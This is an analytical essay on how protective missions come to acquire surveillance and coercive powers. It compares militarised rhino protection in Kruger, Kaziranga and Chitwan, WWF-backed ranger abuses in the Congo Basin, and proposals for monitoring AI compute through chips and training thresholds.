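# When protective missions gain powers of surveillance and force: conservation, weapons control, biosecurity and the monitoring of AI compute

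## Protective missions, coercive powers and the monitoring of AI chips

A protective mission is a programme whose stated purpose is to prevent harm to something valued, such as a species, public health or international peace. These programmes differ widely in what their staff may do to other people. In Kaziranga National Park, in the Indian state of Assam, rangers shoot people to protect rhinos, as the Cambridge academic Bhaskar Vira (2017) wrote in *India's militant rhino protectors are challenging traditional views of how conservation works*. The environmental lawyer Ritwick Dutta, in Scroll.in's *What the controversy over BBC documentary on Kaziranga reminds us about models*, points out that the government never ordered rangers to shoot on sight. In 2010, however, Assam issued a notification restricting when forest staff can be prosecuted for opening fire. A local magistrate must hold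 an enquiry into each shooting, and the police can open a criminal case only if the magistrate finds that it was "unnecessary, unwarranted and excessive" and the state government accepts that finding.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning those weapons, work under very different rules. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows them to request only the information they need for their mandate. They may not record unrelated things they happen to see, and they must work in the least intrusive way that fulfils their mandate. The host state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors also sign a secrecy agreement that runs for five years after they leave the job.

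The ranger and the inspector both serve protective missions. Why do some bodies with such missions acquire powers to watch, arrest, bomb or kill, while others stay within narrow limits? The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have begun to treat the chips that power AI systems as a means of observing and restricting the technology for safety. This monitoring may or may not come to resemble the chemical inspector's work.

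### Coercion, militarisation and function creep

Coercive enforcement means the use of surveillance, search, seizure, arrest, sanctions or armed force to make people or states comply. The term covers both a customs officer who seizes a crate and a pilot who bombs a laboratory, so calling an action coercive is not by itself a criticism.

Militarised conservation is a narrower term, which the geographer Elizabeth Lunstrum (2014) defined in *Green Militarization* as the use of "military and paramilitary personnel, training, technologies, and partnerships" in conservation work. In *Demilitarizing Conservation*, Lunstrum, Massé and colleagues (2025) list the practices it covers: paramilitary training for rangers, soldiers or mercenaries on patrol, retired officers in command, counter-insurgency methods, contracts with military companies, and language that casts the poacher as "the enemy". BIOSEC,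 a research group at the University of Sheffield, treats militarisation as part of conservation's history and links its recent growth to alarm over commercial poaching.

A ranger force can carry guns without being militarised in this sense. Lunstrum and colleagues want to demilitarise national parks, but they do not ask for unarmed rangers, and they call for better law enforcement. They also report criticisms of research on the subject, much of which they wrote themselves. Other scholars and conservationists say this research understates how serious the illegal wildlife trade is, neglects rangers' working conditions, and tends to stop at critique. Much of the scholarship on militarised parks comes from people who oppose militarisation.

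Function creep is the use of powers, data or access for purposes other than the one that justified them. In an example from the AI Now Institute, an employer installs a system to control who enters the building, then uses it to track attendance or check whether staff are wearing face masks. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper on what it meant. Koops defined function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does.

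The word "imperceptibly" is important in that definition because each new use looks like a small extension of the last. There is no obvious moment to object, yet the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. People who call the change "creep" are demanding the debate that nobody held. Koops had databases in mind, but the pattern also applies to physical access and legal powers. The usual defence is purpose limitation, a legal or technical rule that data or access may be used only for the purpose for which it was granted. One example is the ban on recording what a chemical inspector sees by accident.

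### How a problem becomes a security threat

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out securitisation theory, an account of how extraordinary powers arise. Its core idea, that some sentences change the world rather than describe it, comes from the philosophy of language. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding enters a marriage by saying it. On Wæver's view, an official who calls something a security threat does something similar, by claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

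In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson describe a sequence in which someone with standing, such as a minister, an agency or a pressure group, declares that one thing threatens the survival of another, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, measures outside the normal political rules become permissible. For example, according to Lunstrum and colleagues, states and conservation organisations cited organised crime and ecological crisis, began to describe the illegal wildlife trade as a security threat, and so authorised a militarised response. Whether a declaration succeeds depends largely on who makes it and in what circumstances. An issue can also return from emergency to ordinary bargaining, a process called desecuritisation.

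The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, show that the 1998 book was quite vague about who has to accept the claim and how an observer would know that they had. There may be several audiences with different powers. The paper cites a study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for the invasion to go ahead.

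Later scholars also doubted that a dramatic declaration is always necessary. Baele and Thomson describe work on security practices that spread without one, such as building a fence, creating a specialist agency, or connecting a security database to a non-security one. This quieter route looks much like function creep. A protective body can therefore acquire coercive powers through a highly visible emergency or through office routine that few people notice, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the other.

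Securitisation theory does not settle whether a threat is real. A lethal virus is dangerous whatever ministers say about it. The theory's founders regarded securitisation as generally bad because it leaves less room for political argument, but that is a separate judgement, which the evidence from particular cases may or may not support. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities (2026)*, a comparison of policy in the United States, the European Union and China, treats talk of existential risk from AI as a securitising move that mobilises attention, authority and resources. That description could be correct even if the risk is as large as the speakers believe.

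### Why chips are a point of control

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Compute governance means using those chips and data centres to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it. It argues that chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable because they are physical objects. AI developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

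AI chips are detectable because large AI systems need so many of them in one place. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. A site on that scale needs permits and a large power supply, and it usually shows up on satellite images. But an owner could build underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't show what the computers in a building are doing.

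AI chips are excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny everyone else access to it. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can turn a customer away. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and each model has a known speed and memory. Researchers' talent also matters to AI, but it has no comparable unit of measurement.

The concentration of the supply chain makes all of this easier. Sastry and colleagues report that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and market shares in this industry are uncertain in any case. *Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study of supply-chain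 chokepoints, warns that several of its own chip figures are estimates by analysts and trade trackers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls feasible is getting shorter.

Ansari also separates three activities that proposals often blur.

- **Monitoring** means finding out what chips are doing. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip-hours, chip types and power draw, so some of it needs no new technology. Software has told AI training apart from other work with 95% accuracy, but on cooperative systems. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.
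- **Verification** means checking whether a party that says it keeps a rule really does. Here the existing arrangements are thin: Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. Location verification, which checks where an exported chip physically is, belongs under this heading, as do the inspections in proposed AI treaties.
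- **Enforcement** means constraining or penalising those who break the rule. A government can refuse an export licence, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. More speculative designs would have the chip itself halt after a permitted number of operations.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, building on Sastry and colleagues, describes cloud providers as potential record keepers, verifiers and enforcers at once. This distinguishes them from chemical inspectors, who can write a report but cannot switch off the factory. A cloud provider that holds the usage records and can also cut off access to computing could move from monitoring to coercion on instruction alone, without any new equipment.

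Supporters of compute governance are aware of the danger. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the 2024 report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Several of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would govern, and the summary calls suspicion about this "healthy". One of its main recommendations is to leave small-scale computing alone and govern only the very large users, which requires a line between small and large.

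### Training compute and legal thresholds

Lawmakers have set the threshold in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

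*Thomson (2026)*, a technical report on a family of language models, applies the formula in the EU's guidelines for estimating the total from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A developer running 10,000 of them at 40% of peak would perform 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and cross the EU threshold after about 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days. One training stage in *Thomson* used 128 of these chips for just under four days and came to about 8.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The United States set a reporting threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in a 2023 executive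 order that was revoked in January 2025. The same 10,000-chip cluster would need a little over four months to reach that threshold.

Much of the appeal of such a threshold is that regulators can apply it without monitoring most people, but it is a rough measure of danger. *Beyond Training (2026)* notes that existing thresholds impose no duties on inference, the running of a trained model. A capability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model does far more computation for each answer. Developers can also build on someone else's trained model. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds remain useful only as a first screen.

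To close the gap by covering inference, regulators would have to look beyond a small number of enormous training runs to ordinary customers' everyday use of AI, where most of the private information is. A legislature might decide openly that this was worth the loss of privacy. Or officials might begin using existing billing records for this new purpose, which would be textbook function creep.

### Coercion, purpose and protection

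Arguments about protective missions tend to conflate whether enforcement became coercive, whether it exceeded its purpose, and whether what it was meant to protect ended up safer. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

Whether enforcement turned coercive depends on both the powers staff held and what they did, because a legal power may go unused for decades and uniformed staff sometimes use force that no law authorizes.

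Whether enforcement has exceeded its purpose depends on the purpose set out in the founding statute, treaty or contract. A patrol that fires only on armed poachers inside the park is coercive but still within its mission. If police search a clinic's patient list for suspects, the list is no longer serving its original purpose, even though no violence is involved. Vague mandates make this hard to judge, because an agency charged with preserving "security" can expand its activities greatly and still be within its purpose, at least on paper.

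Protection is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Animal numbers can rise because patrols work or because the price of horn has fallen. The comparison is even harder for rare disasters. If nobody was likely to launch a biological attack in the first place, twenty years without one would be expected whether the biosecurity programme was excellent or useless.

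## Armed protection of rhinos in South Africa and India

Rhino parks allow better comparisons than most protective missions because staff count the animals regularly, poachers leave carcasses, and neighbouring reserves have tried different methods at different times. Kruger National Park in South Africa and Kaziranga in Assam both used armed force against poachers. Kaziranga's rhinos multiplied, while Kruger lost three-quarters of its white rhinos between 2011 and 2020.

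### Kruger's turn to military methods

By the 1890s hunters had reduced the southern white rhino to a single population of 20 to 50 animals. By late 2012 there were about 20,430, according to *A Review of the Impact of Militarisation* (2016) by Annecke and Masubelele, scientists at South African National Parks (SANParks), the agency that runs Kruger National Park. When demand for horn rose in Vietnam and China, poachers targeted South Africa because it held most of the world's rhinos. They killed 13 rhinos in the country in 2007, 333 in 2010 and 1,215 in 2014, the worst year. In Kruger alone, SANParks recorded 146 killed in 2010 and 425 in 2012.

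The government first took civilian measures, suspending legal sales of horn, setting new standards for hunting and adding rangers. The killing continued, pictures of mutilated rhinos and orphaned calves spread online, and campaigners demanded force. Annecke and Masubelele describe how the environment department then adopted the campaigners' language, equated poaching with a threat to national security and declared war on poachers. This fits securitisation theory well, except that much of the audience had accepted the claim before officials made it.

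The army then sent two companies, 265 men in all, into the park. Late in 2012 SANParks hired Johan Jooste, a retired army major general, to command its anti-poaching work. Lunstrum's *Green Militarization* describes reconnaissance aircraft, including a drone, that the agency obtained through partnerships with military firms. Jooste and the SANParks ecologist Sam Ferreira report in *An Appraisal of Green Militarization to Protect Rhinoceroses in Kruger National Park* (2018) that from 2013 Kruger raised its ranger numbers from 250 to 400 and directed patrols from a joint operations centre. Rangers trained in ambushes, covert operations and counter-insurgency, according to Massé, Lunstrum and Holterman's *Linking Green Militarization and Critical Military Studies* (2017). In July 2016 a defence company gave SANParks grenade launchers it had designed to flush poachers out of the bush so that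 rangers could arrest them.

In *Interview with Major General Johan Jooste (Retired)* (Hübschle, 2017), Jooste said that law enforcement had grown from 10% to 90% of a ranger's work, and that paramilitary training had started before he arrived. Jooste and Ferreira also point out that the army itself played only a small part. On their account, the park's rangers became more like soldiers. They accept that this counts as militarisation and call it responsible management.

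Most poachers live outside the park, and enforcement spread there too. *Why we must question the militarisation of conservation* (Duffy, Massé and colleagues, 2019) reports from earlier fieldwork that enforcement in South Africa and Mozambique came to include informant networks and raids on people's houses. Jooste's rule that only the police could act outside the park restrains rangers but does little to protect villagers. Conservation International's *Fenced out of nature* describes how reserve staff followed tracks from a cut fence to a house in a village called Dixie. Four hours later police broke down the door, but it was the wrong house, and they found an elderly man and two women inside, all terrified.

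Intelligence work of this kind has been used for other purposes before. In the mid-1980s a private military company ran Operation Lock, a sting against wildlife traffickers that WWF helped to fund. Duffy and colleagues report that the company also gathered intelligence on anti-apartheid activists for the South African state.

### How many suspects rangers have killed

SANParks does not publish the number of people its rangers have shot dead, and outside counts vary widely. Rademeyer (2023), in *Landscape of fear*, puts the number at 150 to 200 suspected poachers in Kruger from 2010 to 2015. *Green Militarization* gave more than 300 over about five years. In September 2015 Joaquim Chissano, a former president of Mozambique, said that rangers had killed 476 Mozambicans since January 2010. The Zimbabwean (2015) printed his yearly figures, which rose from 54 in 2010 to 110 in 2014. Citizen Digital's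 *Nearly 500 poachers killed in S Africa’s Kruger since 2010* noted that Chissano gave no source for his figures.

A SANParks spokesman called Chissano's total "highly overinflated" and declined to offer another, according to Torchia's Associated Press report, *South Africa says former Mozambican leader’s data on poacher deaths in Kruger*. Yet two months earlier a Kruger press officer had told a seminar in Mozambique that rangers shot dead 13 Mozambican poachers in 2013 and seven in 2014, allAfrica's *80 per cent of poachers in Kruger Park are Mozambicans* (2015) reports. Chissano's figures for those years were 106 and 110. Both men were counting Mozambicans killed in the same park, so different definitions cannot explain so large a gap. Rademeyer's range lies between the two and is probably the safest to use, but only the agency's own records could establish the true number.

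The formal rules are strict. Rangers must try to arrest suspects and may fire if someone threatens them with lethal force. The police open a file on every death and refer it to prosecutors. Jooste told Hübschle that he rejected shoot-to-kill. He also listed the conviction of a ranger among the five main risks he managed, so he evidently thought this was possible.

How closely rangers follow the rules is harder to establish. One Mozambican villager told the Mail & Guardian that rangers had found three men sleeping and shot them as they ran. The account seems to be second-hand, the men had two firearms, and a court later convicted the survivor on poaching-related charges. Cases like this need independent investigation, which is the job of the police, but Rademeyer describes the local stations as riddled with corruption. In 2018 investigators arrested a former commander of the police station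 inside Kruger as an alleged member of a horn-trafficking network.

Rangers and soldiers have died too, though in much smaller numbers. Jooste said in 2017 that poachers had not killed any rangers in ten years. By 2023 Rademeyer counted at least two field rangers and a policeman killed, as well as seven soldiers. Five of the soldiers died in a helicopter crash and two in accidental shootings. Shootings of suspects have continued. Rangers killed three in one night-time encounter in June 2024, according to SANParks' *Rangers face off with poachers* (2024), and SANParks' *Relentless fight against rhino poaching in Kruger National Park* (2026) reports another death on 6 February 2026.

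### What happened to Kruger's rhinos

Kruger's rhino populations fell sharply under a programme meant to keep the animals alive. White rhinos fell from about 10,621 in 2011 to 2,607 in 2020, and black rhinos fell from around 415 in 2013 to about 202.

The national toll peaked in 2014, then fell to 1,028 in 2017 and 594 in 2019, before the pandemic cut it further. Jooste could cite this decline in his defence. In 2017 he claimed "success, not victory", and he described law enforcement as a way of buying time while others worked on the demand for horn. But a shrinking herd offers poachers fewer targets, and Rademeyer notes that the remaining rhinos became harder to find. The number of carcasses can therefore fall by half without any rhino becoming safer. The poaching rate, the share of living rhinos that poachers kill in a given period, is the better measure of protection.

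Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, measured the rate of poaching in Kruger and ten neighbouring reserves, using quarterly data from 2017 to 2023. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos in that period, about 6.5% of the population each year. From 2017 to 2021, the only years with cost data, the reserves spent roughly $74 million on protection, or about $3,120 per rhino per year. Most of the money went on rangers, tracking dogs, access controls and cameras, and the spending helped to produce more than 700 arrests.

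Over the same seven years, eight of the reserves also dehorned 2,284 rhinos. A vet sedates the animal, cuts off both horns above the growth plate with a chainsaw, and wakes it. The horns grow back, so the team has to return about every 18 months.

The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on crime. In a simplified form, a poacher goes into the park if

s × R > p × F

where s is the chance of getting away with a horn, R is what the horn will earn, p is the chance of punishment and F is how bad the punishment would be. Patrols and prison sentences act mainly on p and F. In Greater Kruger p stays low, because insiders sell information on patrols and courts often let suspects out on bail. Dehorning acts on R, and a poacher doesn't have to guess whether it has happened.

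### What the dehorning study can show

Kuiper and colleagues ran two analyses. The first compared poaching rates with the intensity of 11 measures at once, across all the reserves and quarters. Dehorning every rhino on a reserve was associated with about 75% less poaching, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 57% to 87%. The intervals for the other ten measures all included zero.

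The second analysis covered seven reserves that had dehorned nearly all their rhinos within a month or two. Kuiper and colleagues knew when each reserve had done this, and fitted one trend to the poaching rate before that date and another to the rate afterwards. The drop between the two trends was 78%, with an interval of 38% to 92%. Dehorning cost $570 per operation and used about 1.2% of the protection budget.

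A before-and-after comparison at one reserve would be weak evidence, because poaching might have fallen for another reason, such as a drop in the price of horn or the arrest of the local gang. But these seven reserves dehorned at different times: two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. Any other explanation has to fit all of those dates. The pandemic lockdowns of 2020 could have made dehorning look more effective at the two reserves that dehorned in late 2019, but they can't explain a sudden fall in poaching in early 2019 or mid-2022. Kuiper and colleagues also checked that no other measure had changed abruptly around the time of dehorning.

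However, the study was observational. Managers chose when to dehorn, and they may well have done so after unusually bad spells, when poaching would have eased somewhat anyway. The analysis adjusts for earlier trends, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Displacement is a larger worry. If poachers leave a dehorned reserve and kill horned rhinos next door, comparing the two reserves exaggerates the benefit of dehorning. Kuiper and colleagues partly address this by showing that poaching across all 11 reserves together was lower when more rhinos had been dehorned. But gangs could also move beyond those reserves. In KwaZulu-Natal, a province well to the south, poachers killed 133 rhinos in the first half of 2022, against 33 in the same months of 2021. The Outlier reports that the province lost 325 in 2023, and that losses fell by nearly 30% in 2024 after a dehorning programme in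 its main rhino park. Nobody knows how well dehorning would work if there were no horned rhinos left to hunt.

Vets have to leave a stump of 5 to 15 centimetres of horn at the base, and some gangs will kill for it. Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos during the study, 107 of them in Kruger in 2022 and 2023, when horned and dehorned rhinos there were poached at similar rates. Kruger was not one of the seven reserves behind the 78% figure. Dehorning there was slower and less complete, and the poaching rate fell by just over half, from 7.5% to 3.4% a year. Poaching for stumps and regrowth became a growing problem in 2024 and 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* (2025).

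Kuiper and colleagues found no statistical evidence that rangers, dogs or cameras reduced poaching, but they warn that this does not show those measures to be useless. The data were sparse, and all the uncertainty intervals were consistent with a real benefit. Managers may also send more patrols to the places where poaching is worst, which would make patrols look ineffective even if they helped. Every reserve had some protection, so the study compared more enforcement with less and could not show what would have happened with none. Kuiper and colleagues expect that without any risk of arrest, poachers would have kept killing rhinos for their horn stumps.

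Poachers killed 230 rhinos in South Africa from January to August 2026, down from 248 in the same months of 2025, according to government data reported in *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026). Kruger lost 114 rhinos in the 2026 period, and KwaZulu-Natal's losses fell from 67 to 29. The country had at least 15,096 rhinos at the end of 2025, 4.9% more than a year earlier. The environment department links the decline in poaching to dehorning and stronger law enforcement, but national totals don't show how much each contributed.

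### Corruption among the enforcers

In October 2026 a court in Kruger convicted Rodney Landela, a former regional ranger, of illegally hunting a white rhino and of possessing a firearm with intent to commit a crime. It also convicted a former state veterinary technician. The case had taken about ten years, and prosecutors had withdrawn four of the six original charges, including theft of the horns, according to SAnews' *SANParks welcomes guilty verdict in decade-long rhino poaching case* (2026).

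Landela was a senior employee, and many others were also implicated. Head ranger Cathy Dreyer told National Geographic that Kruger dismissed 42 staff between 2009 and 2021 over alleged involvement in rhino poaching. Auditors and police later found evidence that syndicates had paid at least 50 employees. Rademeyer links 14 of the 20 rangers in one southern section to poaching networks. He also reports fears that 40%, or even 70%, of the park's law enforcement staff were helping poachers or otherwise corrupt. Those percentages are insiders' estimates and deserve less weight than the evidence of payments, but Dreyer said that nobody could now enter Kruger to poach without inside help.

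Ngwenya, in *Poachers’ partners*, links rangers' collusion to poor wages, debt and family ties to the syndicates. Most rangers live in the same villages as the gangs. In ENACT's *Organised crime and corruption fuel Kruger Park rhino poaching* (2023), Dreyer says that many of the rangers who gave in had received threats against their families.

SANParks introduced compulsory lie-detector tests, and across the 11 reserves in the dehorning study, 129 people lost their jobs after failing one. Corruption is especially damaging to a militarised force because much of its advantage depends on keeping patrol plans and rhino locations secret. A corrupt ranger can sell that information to poachers, but it is of little use to them if a vet has already removed the horns, which is one reason Kuiper and colleagues give for dehorning's success.

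### Kaziranga and legal immunity for guards

Guards in Kaziranga have a legal protection that Kruger's rangers lack. Under section 197 of the Indian criminal procedure code in force in 2010, courts could not try certain officials for acts done on duty unless the government consented. The section also let states extend the protection that soldiers had to forces that keep public order, and Assam issued a notification that year extending it to forest staff who use firearms.

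An unlawful killing is still unlawful under the notification, but a family that believes guards shot an innocent man cannot simply have the police investigate. Even if the magistrate agrees with the family, the government that employs the guards makes the final decision.

In February 2017 the BBC's Justin Rowlatt reported in *Kaziranga: The park that shoots people to protect rhinos* that the park's guards had shot dead 106 people in twenty years, while poachers had killed one guard. In 2015 guards killed more people than poachers killed rhinos. The dead included Gaonbura Kealing, a young man with a severe disability, whose father said he had been looking for stray cows. In 2016 guards shot and maimed a seven-year-old boy. The park admitted a mistake and paid compensation. One guard told Rowlatt that he had orders to shoot anybody he saw at night. The park's director said that guards first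 challenged intruders and tried to arrest them.

The official reply came mainly from the National Tiger Conservation Authority, the central government body that oversees India's tiger reserves, including Kaziranga. It called the reporting "grossly erroneous", said that Rowlatt had misrepresented legal protection as a shoot-to-kill policy, and barred the BBC from filming in any tiger reserve for five years. The authority had a point, since the government has not ordered guards to shoot on sight. But the ban did not address the death toll. Guards who rarely face a criminal investigation may shoot too readily even without such an order.

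Defenders of Kaziranga's armed protection cite the official rhino counts, which rose from 366 in 1966 to 2,048 in 2009 and 2,613 in 2022. Poachers killed no rhinos anywhere in Assam in 2022, for the first time in decades.

The 2010 notification can explain little of this increase, since about three-quarters of the growth since 1966 came before it. Poaching then got worse, and Kaziranga lost 27 rhinos in 2013. The counts are good evidence that a well-guarded park can bring back a species, and armed guards who sometimes killed people were part of that for many years. But the counts do little to show that shielding those guards from prosecution helped.

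The counts also don't show that tougher enforcement would have been enough in Kruger. Kaziranga's core area is about 430 square kilometres and Kruger covers 19,200, so the same number of guards can watch Kaziranga's core far more closely. Even in 2013, poachers took only a little over 1% of Kaziranga's rhinos, whereas Kruger was losing 7.5% a year before it dehorned its rhinos.

### Soldiers and shared revenue in Nepal

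Nepal went further than either park by using its army, which has guarded Chitwan National Park since the 1970s. Since the 1990s, Nepali law has also directed between 30% and 50% of a park's income to communities in the surrounding buffer zone, which spend it on local development and conservation.

Nepal had 752 rhinos in 2021, most of them in Chitwan. The best evidence that the soldiers mattered comes from the civil war, when the army left many of its park posts to fight Maoist rebels. Chitwan's rhinos fell from 544 in 2000 to 372 in 2005, and recovered after the war ended and the soldiers returned. Revenue sharing was already in place during the collapse, so it was not enough without guards. It is unknown whether guards alone would have been enough, because Chitwan has had both since then.

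Sharing money did not prevent abuse either. In July 2020 a young man named Rajkumar Chepang died days after soldiers detained him in Chitwan. Amnesty International and a Nepali land-rights group reported that the soldiers had beaten him.

### The dispute over militarised conservation

Duffy and colleagues make a moral argument and a practical one. The moral argument is that militarised conservation is "fundamentally unjust" even where it saves animals, because poor people living near parks bear the violence and surveillance. Rhino counts can't refute this argument, because someone who thinks protecting rhinos didn't justify 106 deaths at Kaziranga will not change their mind on learning that the population grew by a few hundred.

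Duffy and colleagues argue on practical grounds that force leads to poor conservation in the long run. They say it fails to address the poverty and demand behind poaching, takes money and staff from other work, and turns neighbours against the park. They also point to Botswana, whose army took over anti-poaching in the 1980s. Eight years later the country had no wild black rhinos and only about 20 white ones.

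This is too strong as a general claim. Kaziranga and Chitwan have kept armed guards for decades and now have far more rhinos than when the guarding began. The critics' case is much stronger in Kruger, where rhino numbers collapsed during the military build-up and Kuiper and colleagues could not detect a benefit from extra enforcement, though nobody can say how many rhinos would have survived there with fewer rangers.

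The two sides largely agree that rangers' effort has been diverted from conservation to law enforcement. The 90% figure for law enforcement comes from Jooste himself. Duffy and colleagues object that rangers no longer have time for ecological monitoring, and they cite rising rates of post-traumatic stress among Kruger's staff. Jooste did not deny the strain, and the park brought in psychologists. He thought the diversion was justified despite the strain while the poachers were armed, and said rangers would return to conservation if armed poaching stopped.

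The sharpest disagreement is about how much enforcement has alienated Kruger's neighbours. Jooste and Ferreira complain that the critics rely on interviews and selected quotations and never test a hypothesis that could turn out false. The criticism is fair, but their own estimate is no better. They start with 7,500 people whom SANParks knew to be involved in poaching in Kruger, add a household of three or four and fifteen friends for each, and conclude that enforcement could have alienated about 4.5% of the park's South African neighbours. The fifteen friends are an assumption, and the method leaves out people whom the police searched by mistake, such as the family in Dixie.

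Jooste and Ferreira add that SANParks held 30 public meetings about its management plan and heard no complaints about rangers, and that some people asked for more of them. This is some evidence of local support, since villagers near Kruger suffer from violent crime and may well want better policing. But people who are afraid of rangers are unlikely to say so at a meeting organised by the rangers' employer. Jooste and Ferreira call for a proper study of what the park's neighbours think.

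In 2017 Jooste also challenged his critics to name one community or demand-reduction project that would reduce poaching before 2020, and doubted that "selling beads at the gate" would do it. By the end of 2019, four of the reserves near Kruger had dehorned their rhinos, a measure that neither side had in mind and that does nothing about poverty or about demand in Vietnam.

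## Ranger forces funded or run by charities in the Congo Basin

SANParks and the state of Assam employ their own rangers, so a family with a complaint about a shooting at least knows which authority is responsible. In the Congo Basin, the rainforest region of Central Africa, this is often harder to tell because the state gives rangers their legal powers, a charity pays or manages them, and foreign governments and private donors fund the charity.

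Charities took on this work partly because states were short of money. African Parks, based in South Africa, has managed parks for governments since 2003. According to its annual report (African Parks, 2026), its founders hoped to attract new funding as state budgets for parks declined. The World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) took joint charge of one Congolese park partly so that a German state bank and the European Union could fund the park more easily.

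### Who pays the rangers and who commands them

That park was Salonga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), which is larger than Belgium and has about 300 rangers. *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation* (Pillay, Knox and MacKinnon, 2020) describes the agreement that WWF signed in August 2015 with ICCN, the state parks agency. WWF appointed the park's director, but ICCN appointed the deputy director, who commanded the rangers. The agreement barred WWF from interfering with the command of patrols and did not mention human rights.

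ICCN was supposed to pay each ranger about $45 a month, but the park's own review in 2018 found that the rangers' only income was bonuses, which WWF paid. WWF could therefore cut off their income, but it could not discipline or dismiss them.

Villagers had no obvious way to complain, because military courts tried rangers accused of crimes and Salonga has few roads. In 2018 a Congolese civil society group, APEM, surveyed 231 people in 11 villages near the park, and 56 of them said rangers or soldiers had physically attacked them. Only a third of those alleging physical or sexual abuse had reported it to the police or another authority.

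African Parks has more direct control. Governments still own the parks and set policy, but African Parks handles all management, including law enforcement. At the end of 2025 it ran 24 protected areas in 13 countries. Mongabay's *A thin green line* (2025) reports that African Parks commands 2,119 rangers, the largest standing ranger force in Africa.

Rangers' work is dangerous. On the night of 30 September to 1 October 2026, attackers killed a ranger and burned down a station in the DRC's Okapi Wildlife Reserve. *Congo-Kinshasa* (allAfrica, 2026) attributes the attack to the ADF, a rebel group. In 2013 rebels seized the area around a WWF-backed reserve in the Central African Republic, and WWF hired a private security firm to deal with them. Pillay and colleagues judged this reasonable and credited the firm with helping to save the lives of WWF staff. Rangers who may meet rebels need weapons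 and sometimes the support of soldiers, but many of the people they meet in the forest have come to fish or to hunt for food.

### What the WWF panel investigated

In March 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that armed guards in parks supported by WWF had shot, whipped and sexually assaulted villagers, and beaten some unconscious. It accused WWF of funding and equipping these guards, and some WWF staff of ignoring the abuse. According to the BBC's *WWF vows to 'do more' after human rights abuse reports*, the investigation took a year, covered six countries and drew on more than 100 interviews and thousands of pages of documents.

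WWF then commissioned an independent review. Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, chaired the panel, which included John Knox, the UN's first special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, and Kathy MacKinnon, who chaired an international commission on protected areas. A law firm's team examined WWF's internal documents with them and interviewed current and former staff. The pandemic prevented the panel's planned visits to the parks, so its members spoke to people by telephone and video.

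Pillay's panel examined what WWF's staff knew about alleged crimes by rangers and how they responded, but did not try to establish whether the crimes had occurred. Staff in Cameroon had heard of beatings by rangers as early as 2008, and staff in the DRC and the Republic of Congo had heard similar allegations by 2016. WWF continued to support the rangers, which the panel did not treat as a breach in itself. The panel asked whether WWF had done enough to prevent and respond to abuse, and found its record especially weak in the Congo Basin.

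They rejected or could not support several other charges. They found no evidence that WWF staff had directed or taken part in abuse, that WWF money had bought firearms for Salonga's rangers, or that WWF offices had set up or run informant networks. They called WWF's support for forest departments in India, which included equipment such as boots, vehicles and night-vision devices, "measured and appropriate".

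### How WWF handled the reports from Salonga

Four months before the 2015 agreement, WWF's Congo office rated ranger abuse of villagers a low risk. Its only precaution was to recruit a senior park director, who then had no power to hire, discipline or dismiss rangers.

In December 2016 a staff member emailed senior colleagues that three to five Salonga rangers reportedly went on trial each year for abuses on patrol. The email also passed on an allegation that rangers had tortured women in detention. Managers at WWF's country office decided in March 2017 to investigate but did not do so. The country director and the park director argued that the incidents predated WWF's agreement and that ICCN would react badly. A year later, the office's conservation director took the matter to WWF's regional office, and the country director criticised him for raising it.

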